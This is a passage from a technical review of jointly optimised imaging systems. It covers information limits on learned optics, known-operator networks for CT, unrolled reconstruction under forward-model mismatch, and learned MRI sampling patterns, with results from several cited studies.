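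## When a better measurement can improve the task

Joint training can improve a system only if some other measurement would serve the task better than the conventional one. Information theory sets a limit on how much any measurement can help. A camera that reads every pixel of a sharp image is already close to that limit, so learning the lens can improve it very little. Joint training can help more when the detector records less information than the lens transmits, or when no lens can form a sharp image of the whole scene.

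### The data-processing inequality

Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. If an object belongs to one of two equally common classes, the uncertainty about its class C is 1 bit before any measurement. I(C; Y) is then 1 bit if the measurement Y always reveals the class, and 0 if Y is unrelated to the class.

Imaging and classification form a chain:

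C → X → Y → Ĉ

The class C influences the object X, the acquisition process turns X into the measurement Y, and the task network turns Y into its answer Ĉ. Each step receives only the output of the step before it. For any such chain, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(C; Ĉ) ≤ I(C; Y) ≤ I(C; X)

The network computes Ĉ from Y, so Y and Ĉ together contain no more information about the class than Y alone. Ĉ alone cannot contain more than the pair, so it contains at most as much as Y.

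A related result, Fano's inequality, gives a minimum error rate based on how much information about the class is missing. With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty is 3.3 bits. If the measurement supplies only 1 of those bits, every classifier, whatever its size, will be wrong at least about 40% of the time. A different acquisition can lower this minimum by supplying more information. In the two-pixel example, pixel 2 supplied no information about the class, so accuracy stayed at 50%.

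### A detector that reads every pixel

In *End-to-End Optimization of Incoherent Imaging for Classification Under Detector-Limited Readout*, Wang, Chen, Vaidya and Soljačić study how much a phase mask can raise the ceiling on task performance. They consider incoherent light, such as light from ordinary scenes, in which waves from different points do not interfere and their intensities add. The mask's PSF has no negative values because it describes intensity, and its values sum to at most 1 because a passive mask can redirect light but not create it.

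Theorem 1 of the paper concerns a detector that records every pixel and adds Gaussian noise ε of the same variance to each. If A is the blur that the mask produces, then

I(C; AX + ε) ≤ I(C; X + ε)

The right-hand side corresponds to ideal imaging, in which the light from each point lands on its own pixel. No passive mask gives more information about the class than ideal imaging does.

The proof starts from the fact that A cannot amplify any pattern in the image. For example, a blur might keep half of each pixel's light in place and send a quarter to each of its two neighbours. This blur leaves a uniform image unchanged, halves the strength of a wave that repeats every four pixels, and erases a wave that alternates from one pixel to the next.

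A noisy reading of a weakened signal is statistically equivalent to an ideal reading that is degraded afterwards. Suppose a mask halves a wave of strength x and the noise has variance 1. The masked detector reads 0.5x plus noise of variance 1, while the ideal reading is x plus noise of variance 1. Halving the ideal reading gives 0.5x plus noise of variance 0.25, and adding fresh noise of variance 0.75 gives exactly the same statistics as the masked reading. By the data-processing inequality, the masked reading therefore contains no more information about the class than the ideal one. The argument would fail for a mask that doubled the wave, because the fresh noise would need a negative variance, 1 − 4 = −3.

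A good focusing lens comes close to ideal imaging at one wavelength and one distance. When Wang and colleagues simulated full readout, joint training did no better than using such a lens.

The theorem limits information, but a trained network may use only part of the information it receives. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) proves that no processing step can help an ideal classifier, which knows the true probabilities. It also proves that, with equal numbers of training examples from each class, some processing step always helps a classifier that must estimate each class's average from a finite number of examples. Suppose each example consists of 2,000 numbers, the class averages are three standard deviations apart, and there are 1,000 training examples per class. The paper's formula then gives an error rate of 10.6%. Projecting the data onto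 1,000 numbers, while keeping the whole difference between the classes, lowers the error to 8.8%. The ideal classifier's error is 6.7% in both cases. The projection helps because it removes directions in which the classes do not differ, so the classifier no longer has to estimate averages along them.

The same thing happened with a deep network on noisy photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. Denoising the photographs first reduced the classifier's errors, but the benefit shrank as the training set grew. A lens that removes irrelevant detail could help a network with few training examples in the same way. But software can also remove that detail after a full measurement, so this justifies changing the optics only if computation is limited.

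### What a coarse detector loses

Reading every pixel takes time, power and bandwidth. Wang and colleagues give the example of cameras that sort objects on a fast assembly line and note that dense detectors are expensive at some wavelengths outside the visible range. They call a readout detector-limited if it records fewer numbers than the image on the detector contains.

Their model divides this image into blocks of k by k pixels and records one number per block. Block-sum readout adds up all the light in the block, as a single large pixel would. Sparse readout records one pixel and ignores the rest. Masked readout adds up the light in the central s by s pixels of the block, so it equals sparse readout at s = 1 and block-sum readout at s = k. The degraded-copy argument no longer rules out improving on the ordinary lens here, because a sharp lens may put the useful light on pixels that the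 detector never reads.

Coarse sampling also makes fine patterns indistinguishable from broad ones. If a detector reads only the even pixels in a row of eight, numbered 0 to 7, a cosine wave with one cycle across the row gives the readings 1, 0, −1, 0. A wave with five cycles gives the same readings. The high frequency has folded onto the low one, so no software can tell from the readings how much of each was present. If the detector reads every k-th pixel in a row, k frequencies fold together.

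The colour mosaic of an ordinary camera has the same effect, because it samples each colour at only some of the pixels. *Beyond Bayer* uses the data-processing inequality to argue against learned optics for segmentation, but its proof leaves out this undersampling.

### One folded frequency

To measure how well the readings distinguish two classes, Wang and colleagues use d², the squared distance between the class averages in units of the standard deviation within a class. If the readings follow the same bell-shaped distribution in both classes apart from their averages, the best possible classifier is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A distance of 0 gives 50% and a distance of 2 gives 84%. For one set of frequencies that fold together, the formula is

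d² = |Σ qᵣHᵣΔᵣ|² / (Σ |qᵣ|²|Hᵣ|²Sᵣ + k²σ²)

The sums run over the k frequencies in the set. For each frequency r, Δᵣ is the difference between the class averages, Sᵣ is the variance within a class, and Hᵣ is the fraction of the wave that the optics transmit. The weight qᵣ depends on the readout and equals 1 for sparse readout. σ² is the noise variance of a reading. The total d² is the sum of the d² values of the separate sets.

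The optics can change only H, which appears in the class signal and in the within-class variance but not in the noise term. A mask helps if it reduces the variance more than it reduces the signal.

Suppose two frequencies fold together under sparse readout. The low frequency has a class difference of 1 and a within-class variance of 1. The high frequency has no class difference and a within-class variance of 4. The noise term k²σ² is 1. A plain lens that fully transmits both frequencies gives d² = 1/(1 + 4 + 1) = 1/6. A mask that fully transmits only the low frequency gives d² = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The table shows the accuracy of a classifier that uses only this reading, and how the results change when the noise term rises to 10.

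| Optics | d², noise 1 | Correct, noise 1 | d², noise 10 | Correct, noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lens | 1/6 | 58% | 1/15 | 55% |
| Mask that blocks the high frequency | 1/2 | 64% | 1/11 | 56% |

The mask's advantage falls from about 6 percentage points to 1 because the mask removes the high-frequency wave's variance of 4 but not the noise of 10. A mask that transmits half the wave's amplitude would reduce that variance from 4 to 1 and reach 61% at the lower noise level.

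If the detector read every pixel, it would keep the two frequencies apart, and the plain lens would reach a d² of at least 1/2 at the lower noise level without a mask. Here the mask prevents damage that the detector would otherwise cause.

The result also depends on which frequency carries the class signal. If the class difference were at the high frequency, the same mask would remove it and reduce the classifier to chance. Even a mask that blocked only the low frequency would then raise d² just from 1/6 to 1/5, and accuracy from 58% to 59%. Such a mask would also be hard to make, because a PSF without negative values always transmits the broadest patterns well.

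Engineers have long known that the right filter can improve a signal before undersampling. *Shannon Meets Nyquist* (2011) proves that the filter with the highest information capacity keeps only the frequency with the best signal-to-noise ratio in each set of frequencies that fold together. *Distortion-Rate Function of Sub-Nyquist Sampled Gaussian Sources* (2014) finds that the best filter for recovering the signal also removes the weaker bands. According to *Information Loss and Anti-Aliasing Filters in Multirate Systems* (2013), energy and information differ, and a standard filter may do more harm than good unless the designer knows which part of the signal matters. In the folded example, a filter designed to recover the image would keep the high frequency, which has a variance of 4, and lose the whole class signal, as in the two-pixel example.

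### Tests on synthetic classes and small images

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions in simulation, using 550-nanometre green light and a mask whose shape is set by 30 trainable coefficients. In the first experiment, each image contains a faint pair of spots, one brighter and one darker than the background, which swap places between the two classes. Finer random variation covers the spots. The classifier is linear, the best possible kind for such data, and trains on 20,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels.

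With block-sum readout, the trained mask beat the lens at every detector size from 2 by 2 to 32 by 32, with the largest gains at intermediate resolutions. The coarsest detectors lost too much information for either system to do well, and with the finest the lens performed nearly as well as with full readout. With masked readout on a 16 by 16 detector and no noise, the trained mask kept accuracy high even when the detector read only a few pixels per block, while the lens needed much larger windows for similar accuracy. As in the folded example, the learned mask transmitted less of the high frequencies than the lens did.

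In the simulations, adding noise of 2%, 5% and 10% of the average brightness per pixel progressively narrowed the gap between mask and lens, particularly for small windows. The largest gains therefore moved towards intermediate window sizes, where noise does not dominate and the detector has not averaged away most of the fine variation.

To test the role of frequency, they multiplied the class pattern by a cosine wave, which moved the class signal to higher frequencies, and rescaled it to keep its total energy the same. The other settings did not change, including the 2% noise. At middle frequencies the mask still helped, most at intermediate window sizes. At high frequencies it helped with small and intermediate windows, but its advantage shrank as the windows grew. Both systems got worse with large windows, because summing many neighbouring pixels averages out a fine class pattern. Training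 can therefore help even when the class signal is not at low frequencies, but a coarse readout leaves less of that signal to recover.

The tests on real images used MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and SVHN (house numbers from street photographs). The simulation enlarged each picture to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and reduced it to 16 numbers with a 4 by 4 detector. Deep networks replaced the linear classifier, and each result is an average over five random seeds. The trained mask improved accuracy on all three datasets, with the smallest gain on SVHN.

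The frequency content of the three collections fits this order. MNIST digits differ mainly in broad shape, while much of the variation between examples of the same digit is finer. In SVHN, examples of the same digit vary strongly at the low frequencies that distinguish the digits, so a mask cannot suppress this variation without also suppressing the differences between digits. On an 8 by 8 detector, the lens already did well on MNIST, and the mask added little.

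These experiments are better evidence for the mechanism than for its practical value. The seeds capture variation in training, but all the optics were simulated, and the networks trained for only three passes through the data. Enlarged digits also contain no fine texture, and Wang and colleagues expect smaller gains on natural photographs, where edges and texture often identify the object. Their baseline was always a sharply focused lens. A slightly defocused lens also suppresses high frequencies, so without comparing against one, it is unclear how much of the gain requires learning the optics.

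### Where the assumptions fail

Theorem 1 assumes Gaussian noise of constant strength, the same blur everywhere in the image, one wavelength and one depth. Real cameras violate all four assumptions, and the consequences differ for each.

Photon noise grows with brightness, but the conclusion still holds for a detector with photon noise alone. We can start with the photon counts from ideal imaging, move each photon to a pixel chosen at random with probabilities given by the PSF, and discard the photons that the mask would lose. The resulting counts have exactly the same statistics as the counts behind the mask, so the masked measurement is again a degraded copy of the ideal one. This argument also works when the blur varies across the image. Real sensors have both photon noise and read noise, and neither argument covers that combination exactly.

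When read noise dominates, optics that combine light from different points in the scene can beat ideal imaging on some tasks. Suppose two points have brightness x₁ and x₂, and the class depends on their sum. Ideal imaging reads each point with noise of variance 1, so the sum has noise of variance 2. Optics that sent both points to one pixel would read the sum with noise of variance 1, with the same total light. A mask with the same blur everywhere cannot do this, because it shifts the light of both points by the same distance.

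In colour imaging, a real lens may perform far below the limit set by ideal imaging. Park and Park (2026), in *Information-optimized color metalenses for camera imaging*, simulate a metalens, a flat lens made of pillars smaller than the wavelength of light. In the conventional design, red, green and blue light are brightest at 347, 387 and 448 micrometres behind the lens. The sensor is at 347 micrometres, so red is sharp and blue is badly blurred. Park and Park changed only the pillar widths, choosing them to maximise the information that the raw sensor readings carry about the finished colour picture.

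The new design raised this information by 15.8%, from 0.506 to 0.586 bits per pixel, although it collected 14% less light. It gave up some sharpness in red to improve blue. Across seven test scenes, it reduced colour errors by an average of 17% and improved PSNR by an average of 0.3 decibels, with gains on five of the seven. At a few tens of electrons per pixel, the new design did worse than the original because the lost light mattered more than the better colour balance. A control design that maximised contrast across wavelengths raised that contrast by 44.6% but reduced the information by 17.4%. The experiment tested image recovery, not classification. The simulated sensor also has a Bayer mosaic, which folds 64 scene frequencies into one, so the experiment does not separate gains in colour focus from gains in handling the coarse readout.

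Depth creates a similar gap, because a conventional lens focuses at one distance. *Learning Wavefront Coding for Extended Depth of Field Imaging* (2019) notes that an ordinary lens's blur varies so much with defocus that software must know the object's distance to remove it. Optics with nearly the same blur at every distance avoid this problem but lose some detail. *Wide field-of-view and large depth-of-field metalenses* (2025) reports two built systems for tiny endoscopes. One uses software to sharpen its pictures and resolves 30 line pairs per millimetre for objects from 1 to 300 millimetres away. The other forms sharp pictures directly and resolves 115, but only from 0.4 to 2 millimetres. Their apertures differ by a factor of five, so the figures illustrate the trade-off between depth range and detail but do not isolate its cause.

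Photographers have a simpler way to extend the depth of field, which is to narrow the aperture and accept less light. Cossairt, Gupta and Nayar (2013), in *When Does Computational Imaging Improve Performance?*, derive how much better coded optics can be. For optics that block no light, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by a factor G that satisfies

G < √(2(1 + σᵣ²/J))

Here J is the average number of photons per pixel with the narrow aperture, and σᵣ² is the variance of the read noise. With read noise of 4 electrons, the improvement is at most 5.8-fold at 1 photon per pixel and 1.5-fold at 100. The bound assumes linear decoding with no knowledge of what images usually look like. When Cossairt and colleagues added such knowledge to both systems, the advantage of coded optics shrank further, though their tests predate the networks now used in joint training.

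Theorem 1 does not apply to depth sensing. It requires the answer to affect the measurement only through the object, with the same blur A for every object. In depth sensing, the answer is the object's distance, which changes A. Optics that were perfectly sharp at every distance would remove this cue to distance, so ideal imaging is not the best measurement.

In *Physically Grounded Monocular Depth via Nanophotonic Wavefront Encoding*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) built a metalens that strengthens the cue for distance. It splits the light by polarisation into two images on one sensor. Each point in the scene forms a spot that is shifted slightly in opposite directions in the two images, and the direction of the shift rotates with the point's distance. For their 3-millimetre lens, the calculated rotation is about 43 degrees between objects at 1 and 2 metres, and about 14 degrees between 2 and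 3 metres. They then trained a network, pretrained on ordinary photographs, to estimate distance from the pair of images.

In simulated and physical tests, the system estimated distance more accurately than leading methods that use a single ordinary picture, and about as accurately as one that also uses a laser scanner. In simulation, it also beat methods that infer distance from ordinary defocus. Li and colleagues derived the lens from optical formulas and trained only the network. Their result is therefore evidence that optics can add information about distance, but it doesn't show whether joint training would find such a lens by itself.

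## Building known physics into the network

The information in a measurement limits what any network can achieve, and a network trained on finitely many examples usually falls short of that limit. Designers can close part of the gap by building steps they already know into the network. In CT, for example, the positions of the X-ray source and detector determine which pixels contribute to each reading, so the network does not need to learn this from scans. A step built in this way is called a known operator, and it stays fixed while training adjusts the layers around it. It must be differentiable so that gradients can reach the earlier layers.

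Building a known operator into the network is an inductive bias because it excludes every solution that does not contain the operator's formula. Training then searches fewer possibilities and needs fewer examples if the formula is right, but the best solution may be excluded if it is wrong.

In *Precision Learning* (2017), Maier, Schebesch and colleagues tested the idea on X-ray images of an artificial pelvis with a metal biopsy needle in it. A small network had to estimate, from images at three X-ray energies, how much metal each ray had crossed. X-rays weaken exponentially as they pass through a material, so taking the logarithm of a reading makes its relation to the amount of metal nearly linear. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images, was 0.54 when the network received the plain readings and 0.63 with the logarithm built in. Adding a fixed polynomial step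 raised it to 0.88. The correlation between estimated and true values rose only from 0.950 to 0.955, and the visible improvement was mainly a cleaner background.

### How errors add up

Maier, Syben and colleagues (2019), in *Learning with Known Operators reduces Maximum Training Error Bounds*, derived a limit on the error of such networks at any depth. Suppose that the ideal processing is a chain of steps and that each layer l of the network approximates one step with an error e_l. The error e in any output value then satisfies

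|e| ≤ Σ Λ_l ‖e_l‖

The sum runs over the layers. Λ_l is the Lipschitz constant of all the steps after layer l, meaning the largest factor by which they can magnify a difference in their input, and it equals 1 for the last layer. Each layer's error is therefore amplified by the steps that follow, and a known operator adds nothing to the sum because its error e_l is zero.

For example, a network might approximate a chain of three steps with one layer per step, where step 2 can at most double a difference in its input and step 3 can at most triple it. If every layer makes an error of 0.1, layer 1 contributes up to 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6 to the final error, layer 2 up to 0.3 and layer 3 up to 0.1, for a total of at most 1.0. Replacing layer 1 with the correct formula lowers this limit to 0.4, while replacing layer 3 lowers it only to 0.9. The amplification factors depend on the ideal chain, so choosing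 a different network does not change them.

This limit describes the worst case, in which all errors point the same way and every step magnifies them as much as possible. Real errors partly cancel, and lowering the limit does not guarantee a lower error. The comparison also assumes that each layer approximates one particular step, but ordinary training allows later layers to correct the errors of earlier ones. Maier and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they knew of no way to predict the benefit of a known operator before running the experiment.

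In one experiment that year, they segmented blood vessels in photographs of the retina. A classical method, the Frangi filter, calculates second derivatives of the image and combines them in a formula that gives high scores to dark tubes. Frangi-Net keeps the formula and learns the filters that compute the derivatives. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random vessel pixel scores higher than a random background pixel, was 0.960. A U-Net, a widely used segmentation network, reached 0.974, but Frangi-Net had less than 6% as many trainable parameters. With a learned denoising step in front, Frangi-Net reached 0.972 with 8.5% of the U-Net's parameters, and the difference in AUC from the U-Net was not statistically significant. The known formula reduced the number of parameters but did not improve accuracy. Because the formula is a rule of thumb about the shape of vessels,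 the result is weak evidence about exact physical formulas.

### From worst-case error to training-set size

A limit on the maximum error leaves open how many examples a network needs. Maier, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Risk Estimator for Known Operator Learning*, addressed this with a bound on the expected squared error of a network f̂ that approximates the ideal chain f:

E‖f − f̂‖² ≤ Σ A_l ( C_l²/n_l + κ_l p_l log N / N )

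This sum runs over the learned layers only. A_l is again an amplification factor, computed from the squared Lipschitz constants of the later steps. The approximation term C_l²/n_l is the error that would remain with unlimited data, because a layer of width n_l cannot represent a step of complexity C_l exactly. The estimation term depends on the number of trainable weights p_l, the number of training examples N and a constant κ_l. Increasing N from 64 to 2,048 reduces log N / N from 0.065 to 0.0037, which makes this term about 17 times smaller. Replacing a learned layer with a known operator removes both terms for that layer.

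The proof derives the formula by bounding the error layer by layer. The total error at each layer consists of the error from earlier layers, magnified by at most the current layer's Lipschitz constant, and the new error that the layer adds. The square of a sum of two numbers is at most twice the sum of their squares, so A_l also contains powers of 2. The formula's dependence on N, however, is an assumption about each learned layer. Andrew Barron proved a bound of this form in 1994 for networks with one hidden layer, but whether it holds for many modern networks is an open question.

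### Reconstructing a CT slice

Filtered backprojection, the classical way to turn X-ray readings y into an image x̂, is a chain of four steps:

x̂ = ReLU(Aᵀ K W y)

W multiplies each reading by a weight, K sharpens each view with a filter, and Aᵀ adds each reading to all the pixels its ray crossed (backprojection). ReLU sets negative values to zero. Even W follows from the geometry if the scanner has covered all angles, but if some angles are missing, W has to compensate for the absent rays. In 2019 Maier and colleagues trained W and K for scans with missing angles, and the learned weights resembled those that other researchers had designed by intuition.

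In the 2026 comparison, the physics-aware network learns only W, which has one weight per reading. A scan with 90 views and 256 detector bins gives 90 × 256 = 23,040 readings, and so 23,040 weights. The other network replaces W, K and Aᵀ with one dense matrix that connects every reading to every pixel. For an image of 256 × 256 = 65,536 pixels, the matrix has 65,536 × 23,040 weights, or about 1.51 billion. Storing them takes 5.6 gibibytes, compared with 90 kibibytes for the physics-aware network.

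Maier and colleagues trained both networks on simulated scans of random ellipses at five image sizes. They used up to 64 training images for the three smallest sizes and up to 2,048 for the other two, and averaged over five and three random seeds respectively. To each set of results they fitted the curve

error = floor + σ log N / N

where the floor is the lowest average error in the sweep and the slope σ measures how strongly the error depends on the amount of data. Errors are mean squared errors for the small images and squared relative errors for the two large ones, so they are comparable only within a row.

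| Image size | Dense weights per physics-aware weight | Lowest error, physics-aware | Lowest error, dense | σ, physics-aware | σ, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 64 | 0.0025 | 0.0058 | 0.0085 | 0.069 |
| 16 × 16 | 256 | 0.0010 | 0.0085 | 0.018 | 0.080 |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 0.0008 | 0.0114 | 0.042 | 0.086 |
| 128 × 128 | 16,384 | 0.0030 | 0.0023 | 0.011 | 0.095 |
| 256 × 256 | 65,536 | 0.0009 | 0.0016 | 0.0063 | 0.099 |

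At four of the five sizes, the physics-aware network had the lower error for every amount of training data. At 128 by 128 pixels, it had the lower error until the number of training images reached 2,048, when the dense matrix had a relative error of about 4.7% and the physics-aware network 5.5%. The physics-aware network had come close to its final accuracy with about a thirtieth as many images.

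The number of weights is a poor guide to how much data a network needs. From the smallest image to the third, the ratio of weights rises from 64 to 1,024, but the ratio of slopes falls from 8 to 2. At the largest size, the dense matrix has 65,536 times as many weights, and the ratio of slopes is about 16. The curves fit the errors closely, but this is weak support for the theory because the floor and slope were estimated from the same errors. The curves also cannot be used to predict when the dense matrix would catch up at 256 by 256 pixels, because its floor is the lowest error so far. Maier and colleagues' estimate that it would need ten to a hundred times as many images as the physics-aware network is therefore speculative.

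The reversal at 128 by 128 pixels exposes an assumption in the theory. A known operator contributes zero error only if the ideal processing contains it. The X-ray formula is exact here because the simulator uses it too, but filtered backprojection is the right way to invert it only when there are many views, and these scans had 60. With enough data, the dense matrix learned a better inversion. Maier and colleagues likewise attribute the result to a design meant for scans missing a range of angles, rather than for views spread thinly over all angles.

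A dense matrix is also a weak baseline because it doesn't use the relationships between neighbouring pixels. Stronger evidence comes from comparisons with convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and need far fewer weights.

### Networks that repeat the physics

Classical reconstruction software starts from a rough image m and improves it in many small steps. An unrolled network performs a fixed number of these steps, with a learned part in each:

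m_new = m − η A*(Am − d) + CNN(m)

The forward model A predicts the data that the current image would have produced. The operator A* converts the difference between this prediction and the measured data d into a correction to the image, and the step size η scales that correction. CNN is a convolutional network that makes the image more plausible. *Learning a Variational Network for Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI Data* (Hammernik, Klatzer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design to MRI under the name variational network.

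In MRI, A includes the sampling pattern. If the scanner measured a value of 10 at some point in k-space and the current image gives 8 there, the physics step adjusts the image to bring that value closer to 10. At points the scanner skipped, only the learned part can fill in the value. The physics step suits joint optimisation because it automatically uses the new sampling pattern when training changes it, whereas a network without such a step has to relearn how to use the data.

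The fixed formula still has to be paired with a capable network. In *End-to-End Variational Networks for Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, Sriram, Zbontar and colleagues (2020) compared several versions on knee scans. With random sampling at an acceleration factor of 8, the original variational network, which has about 150,000 parameters, had an SSIM of 0.762. Replacing its small learned parts with U-Nets while keeping the same physics increased the total to 29.5 million parameters and raised the SSIM to 0.870, although the training procedure also changed.

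The 2020 work also addressed a weakness in the formula. A includes a map of each receiver coil's sensitivity, which is higher for nearby tissue. Software estimates these maps from the centre of k-space, and they become less accurate in faster scans, which collect fewer lines there. Sriram and colleagues trained a small extra network to estimate the maps instead. With random sampling, this raised SSIM by 0.003 at an acceleration factor of 4 and by 0.007 at a factor of 8. The gains were smaller for evenly spaced lines. *Discretization-Invariant Unrolled Image Reconstruction with Nemytskii Neural Operators* (2026) adapts the basic design so that the network needs no retraining when the pixel grid changes.

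A CT competition was a better test of the physics step than the dense matrix is. *Near-Exact Recovery for Tomographic Inverse Problems via Deep Learning* (Genzel, Gühring and colleagues, 2022) describes the winning entry. Participants received 4,000 simulated breast images with noise-free readings from 128 views, but the organisers did not disclose the exact scanner geometry. Genzel and colleagues wrote a differentiable X-ray simulator and used gradient descent to find 130 numbers, which were the source distance, the angles and a scaling factor. They then trained a U-Net to clean up filtered backprojections and built an unrolled network from copies of it.

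A strong convolutional network that cleaned up the image in a single pass had a root-mean-square error of 22 × 10⁻⁵. The unrolled network with four rounds reached 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, about 14 times lower. Repeating the physics was not enough by itself, since learned primal-dual, an established unrolled method, reached only 12 × 10⁻⁵. Genzel and colleagues credit much of their gain to starting from pre-trained U-Nets. A small remaining error in their forward model also limited accuracy. They suspect it came from how their simulator adds up the values along each ray, since the geometry was accurate. The network's error roughly halved when they trained it on readings from their own simulator, which matched the forward model exactly.

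### When the formula is wrong

If a detector records 0.9 units per unit of brightness but the software assumes it records one, the physics step moves the image towards a version that is 10% too dark, and repeating the step does not help. *Unrolled RF Holographic Imaging* (2026) points out more generally that an error in the forward model affects every layer of an unrolled network.

If the training scans come from the real detector, the learned part can compensate by learning to brighten its images by about 11%. In much joint training, however, the scans come from a simulator with the same wrong formula. The discrepancy then appears only after the device is built, so the network cannot learn to correct it during training.

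The 2026 bound also suggests that a fixed layer with the wrong formula can be better than a learned layer when there are few training images. The wrong formula adds an error that more data does not reduce, while the learned layer's estimation error keeps falling. If the formula adds a squared error of 0.002 and the learned layer adds 0.1 × log N / N, where 0.1 is roughly the slope for the dense matrix in the CT test, the formula is better up to about 280 training images, ignoring the approximation term.

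The physical model built into a network is sometimes incomplete. *MR imaging in the low-field* (2025) notes that the models in some networks for low-field MRI ignore unevenness in the main magnetic field, which distorts the image and is a serious problem in these scanners.

Yang and Yuan (2026), in *InverseNet*, measured how much reconstruction quality drops when the software's settings don't match the camera. They tested three kinds of camera that reconstruct a scene from fewer readings than it has pixels. One of them records eight video frames in a single picture through a changing mask. In simulation, they shifted the mask by about half a pixel, rotated it by a tenth of a degree, and added small errors in timing and brightness, but left the software's settings unchanged. The reconstruction quality of an unrolled network fell from 34.1 to 15.5 decibels. A classical method with no learned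 parts fell from 26.8 to 15.8, so the network lost its lead. With the true settings, the classical method recovered to 26.0 decibels and the unrolled network to 29.4.

Networks that leave out the formula are also vulnerable to mask errors. In a camera that records many colours at once, a network that does not take the mask as an input fell from 34.7 to 21.9 decibels because its weights had adapted to the mask in the training data. Correct mask settings could not help because the network had no input for them. A similar network that uses the mask recovered from 20.8 to 27.3 decibels when given the correct settings. Explicit physics thus makes an error easier to correct, though its initial effect is no smaller. All these networks were trained without formula errors, so the losses show the effect of errors they had not encountered in training. Yang and Yuan also tested real recordings, but only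 with methods that fit the formula anew for each picture. In those tests, a shifted mask increased the classical method's misfit to the video camera's data about tenfold.

### Learning a correction

A common reply is that training can compensate for errors in the formula. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026) lists this as an advantage of unrolled networks over methods that learn only what plausible images look like. *Solving Inverse Problems with Model Mismatch using Untrained Neural Networks* (Guan, Iqbal and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim on three tasks, each with a deliberately inaccurate formula. The formula used the wrong blur for blurred faces, used the wrong sound wave for seismic data, and left out the fog for foggy streets. The table gives the PSNR in decibels.

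| Task | Network without the formula | Unrolled network trained with the wrong formula | Same, with an explicit correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred faces | 24.0 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| Seismic layers | 22.8 | 24.8 | 27.3 |
| Foggy streets | 21.8 | 29.6 | 31.1 |

The unrolled network with a wrong formula did better than the plain network with none, although it also ran its learned part five times and the plain network only once. Training corrected for part of the error, but the result was unstable. The images stayed poor until the last of the five steps, and the error rose again when Guan and colleagues ran ten. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) reports that unrolled networks generally produce severe artifacts when they run for more steps than in training.

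The explicit correction is a small network that starts from random weights for every new image. It learns the difference between the measurement and the formula's prediction, while the main network learns only what images look like. With the correction, quality improved at every step and stayed stable at ten steps, but reconstruction took about three times as long.

The physics step uses the formula twice, once to predict the data and once to map the difference between predicted and measured data back to the image. *On Learned Operator Correction in Inverse Problems* (2020) therefore corrects both directions, and derives conditions for linear problems under which the result approaches the one the true formula would give.

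A correction flexible enough to account for any difference between prediction and measurement can also treat a real feature of the object, such as a small lesion, as an error in the formula. Guan and colleagues limit this risk by penalising large corrections. The 2026 work on holographic imaging uses a low-rank correction, which can combine only a small number of patterns.

The most restrictive option is to keep the formula and estimate only its physical settings. *Training Adaptive Reconstruction Networks for Blind Inverse Problems* (2022) trains an unrolled network on a family of forward models, then searches for the settings whose reconstruction best reproduces the measurement. Yang and Yuan used a similar search over the position of a shifted video mask and recovered all the reconstruction quality lost to the shift, but they held the other six errors at their true values. This kind of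 calibration suits jointly trained devices because their simulators already calculate how the measurement changes with each setting. Engineers can use the same gradients to estimate the settings of the manufactured device.

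## MRI experiments judged by image quality

Most of the evidence on learned MRI acquisition comes from retrospective undersampling, in which software deletes data from archived scans. One experiment can therefore try dozens of sampling patterns on the same knee scan. Image quality is usually scored with PSNR and SSIM.

### One pattern for every patient

In 2019 Bahadir and colleagues tested LOUPE, which learns one sampling pattern for a whole collection of scans, on knee scans from fastMRI. They used 100 scans for training and 10 for testing, with data that simulated a single receiver coil. They compared LOUPE with uniform random sampling, variable-density random sampling, which is denser near the centre of k-space, and a pattern of the locations with the strongest average signal in the training scans. Each pattern had its own U-Net. The table gives the PSNR for ordinary scans and for scans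 that suppress the signal from fat.

| Pattern | Ordinary, factor 4 | Fat-suppressed, factor 4 | Ordinary, factor 8 | Fat-suppressed, factor 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 26.89 | 26.93 | 25.17 | 25.56 |
| Variable density | 38.79 | 32.74 | 35.82 | 31.32 |
| Strongest signal | 39.05 | 32.77 | 36.69 | 31.28 |
| LOUPE | 40.71 | 33.16 | 38.85 | 31.83 |

Uniform random sampling is a weak baseline because it spends few samples on the centre of k-space. On ordinary scans, any pattern that favours the centre gains more than 10 decibels over it. LOUPE gains 1.7 to 2.2 decibels over the best of the other patterns, but only 0.4 to 0.5 on fat-suppressed scans. These scans are noisier because suppressing fat removes the strongest signal. Their reference images also contain noise, which no reconstruction can predict.

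When LOUPE had to choose whole lines, as an ordinary two-dimensional scan requires, it reached 38.53 decibels on ordinary scans at a factor of 4, against 24.11 for a pattern that skips lines at regular intervals. This 14-decibel margin does not show how much LOUPE would help in clinical practice. Regular gaps produce overlapping copies of the body. Software can separate these copies when several coils record each one at a different strength, but it has little information for doing so with a single coil.

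LOUPE's pattern also worked with some reconstruction methods not used in its training. At a factor of 4, it gave images 1.8 and 2.7 decibels better than the strongest-signal pattern with two classical methods. With a third, which favours smooth regions and sharp edges, its images were 1.4 decibels worse.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Extending LOUPE for K-space Under-sampling Pattern Optimization in Multi-coil MRI*, applied LOUPE to raw data from a 32-channel head coil. They scanned six healthy volunteers and kept 10% of k-space. With MoDL, an unrolled network, the learned pattern reached 42.6 decibels, against 40.4 for a variable-density pattern. With two classical reconstruction methods, the learned pattern was better by 2.0 and 2.4 decibels, so its advantage did not depend on the network used in training.

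The choice of reconstruction network mattered more than the sampling pattern. LOUPE's original U-Net reached a PSNR of 33.0 decibels, almost 10 lower than MoDL. Zhang and colleagues also replaced LOUPE's soft masks with binary ones and a straight-through gradient, which raised the PSNR by 1.3 decibels with MoDL. The 200 test slices came from only two people.

### What learned patterns look like

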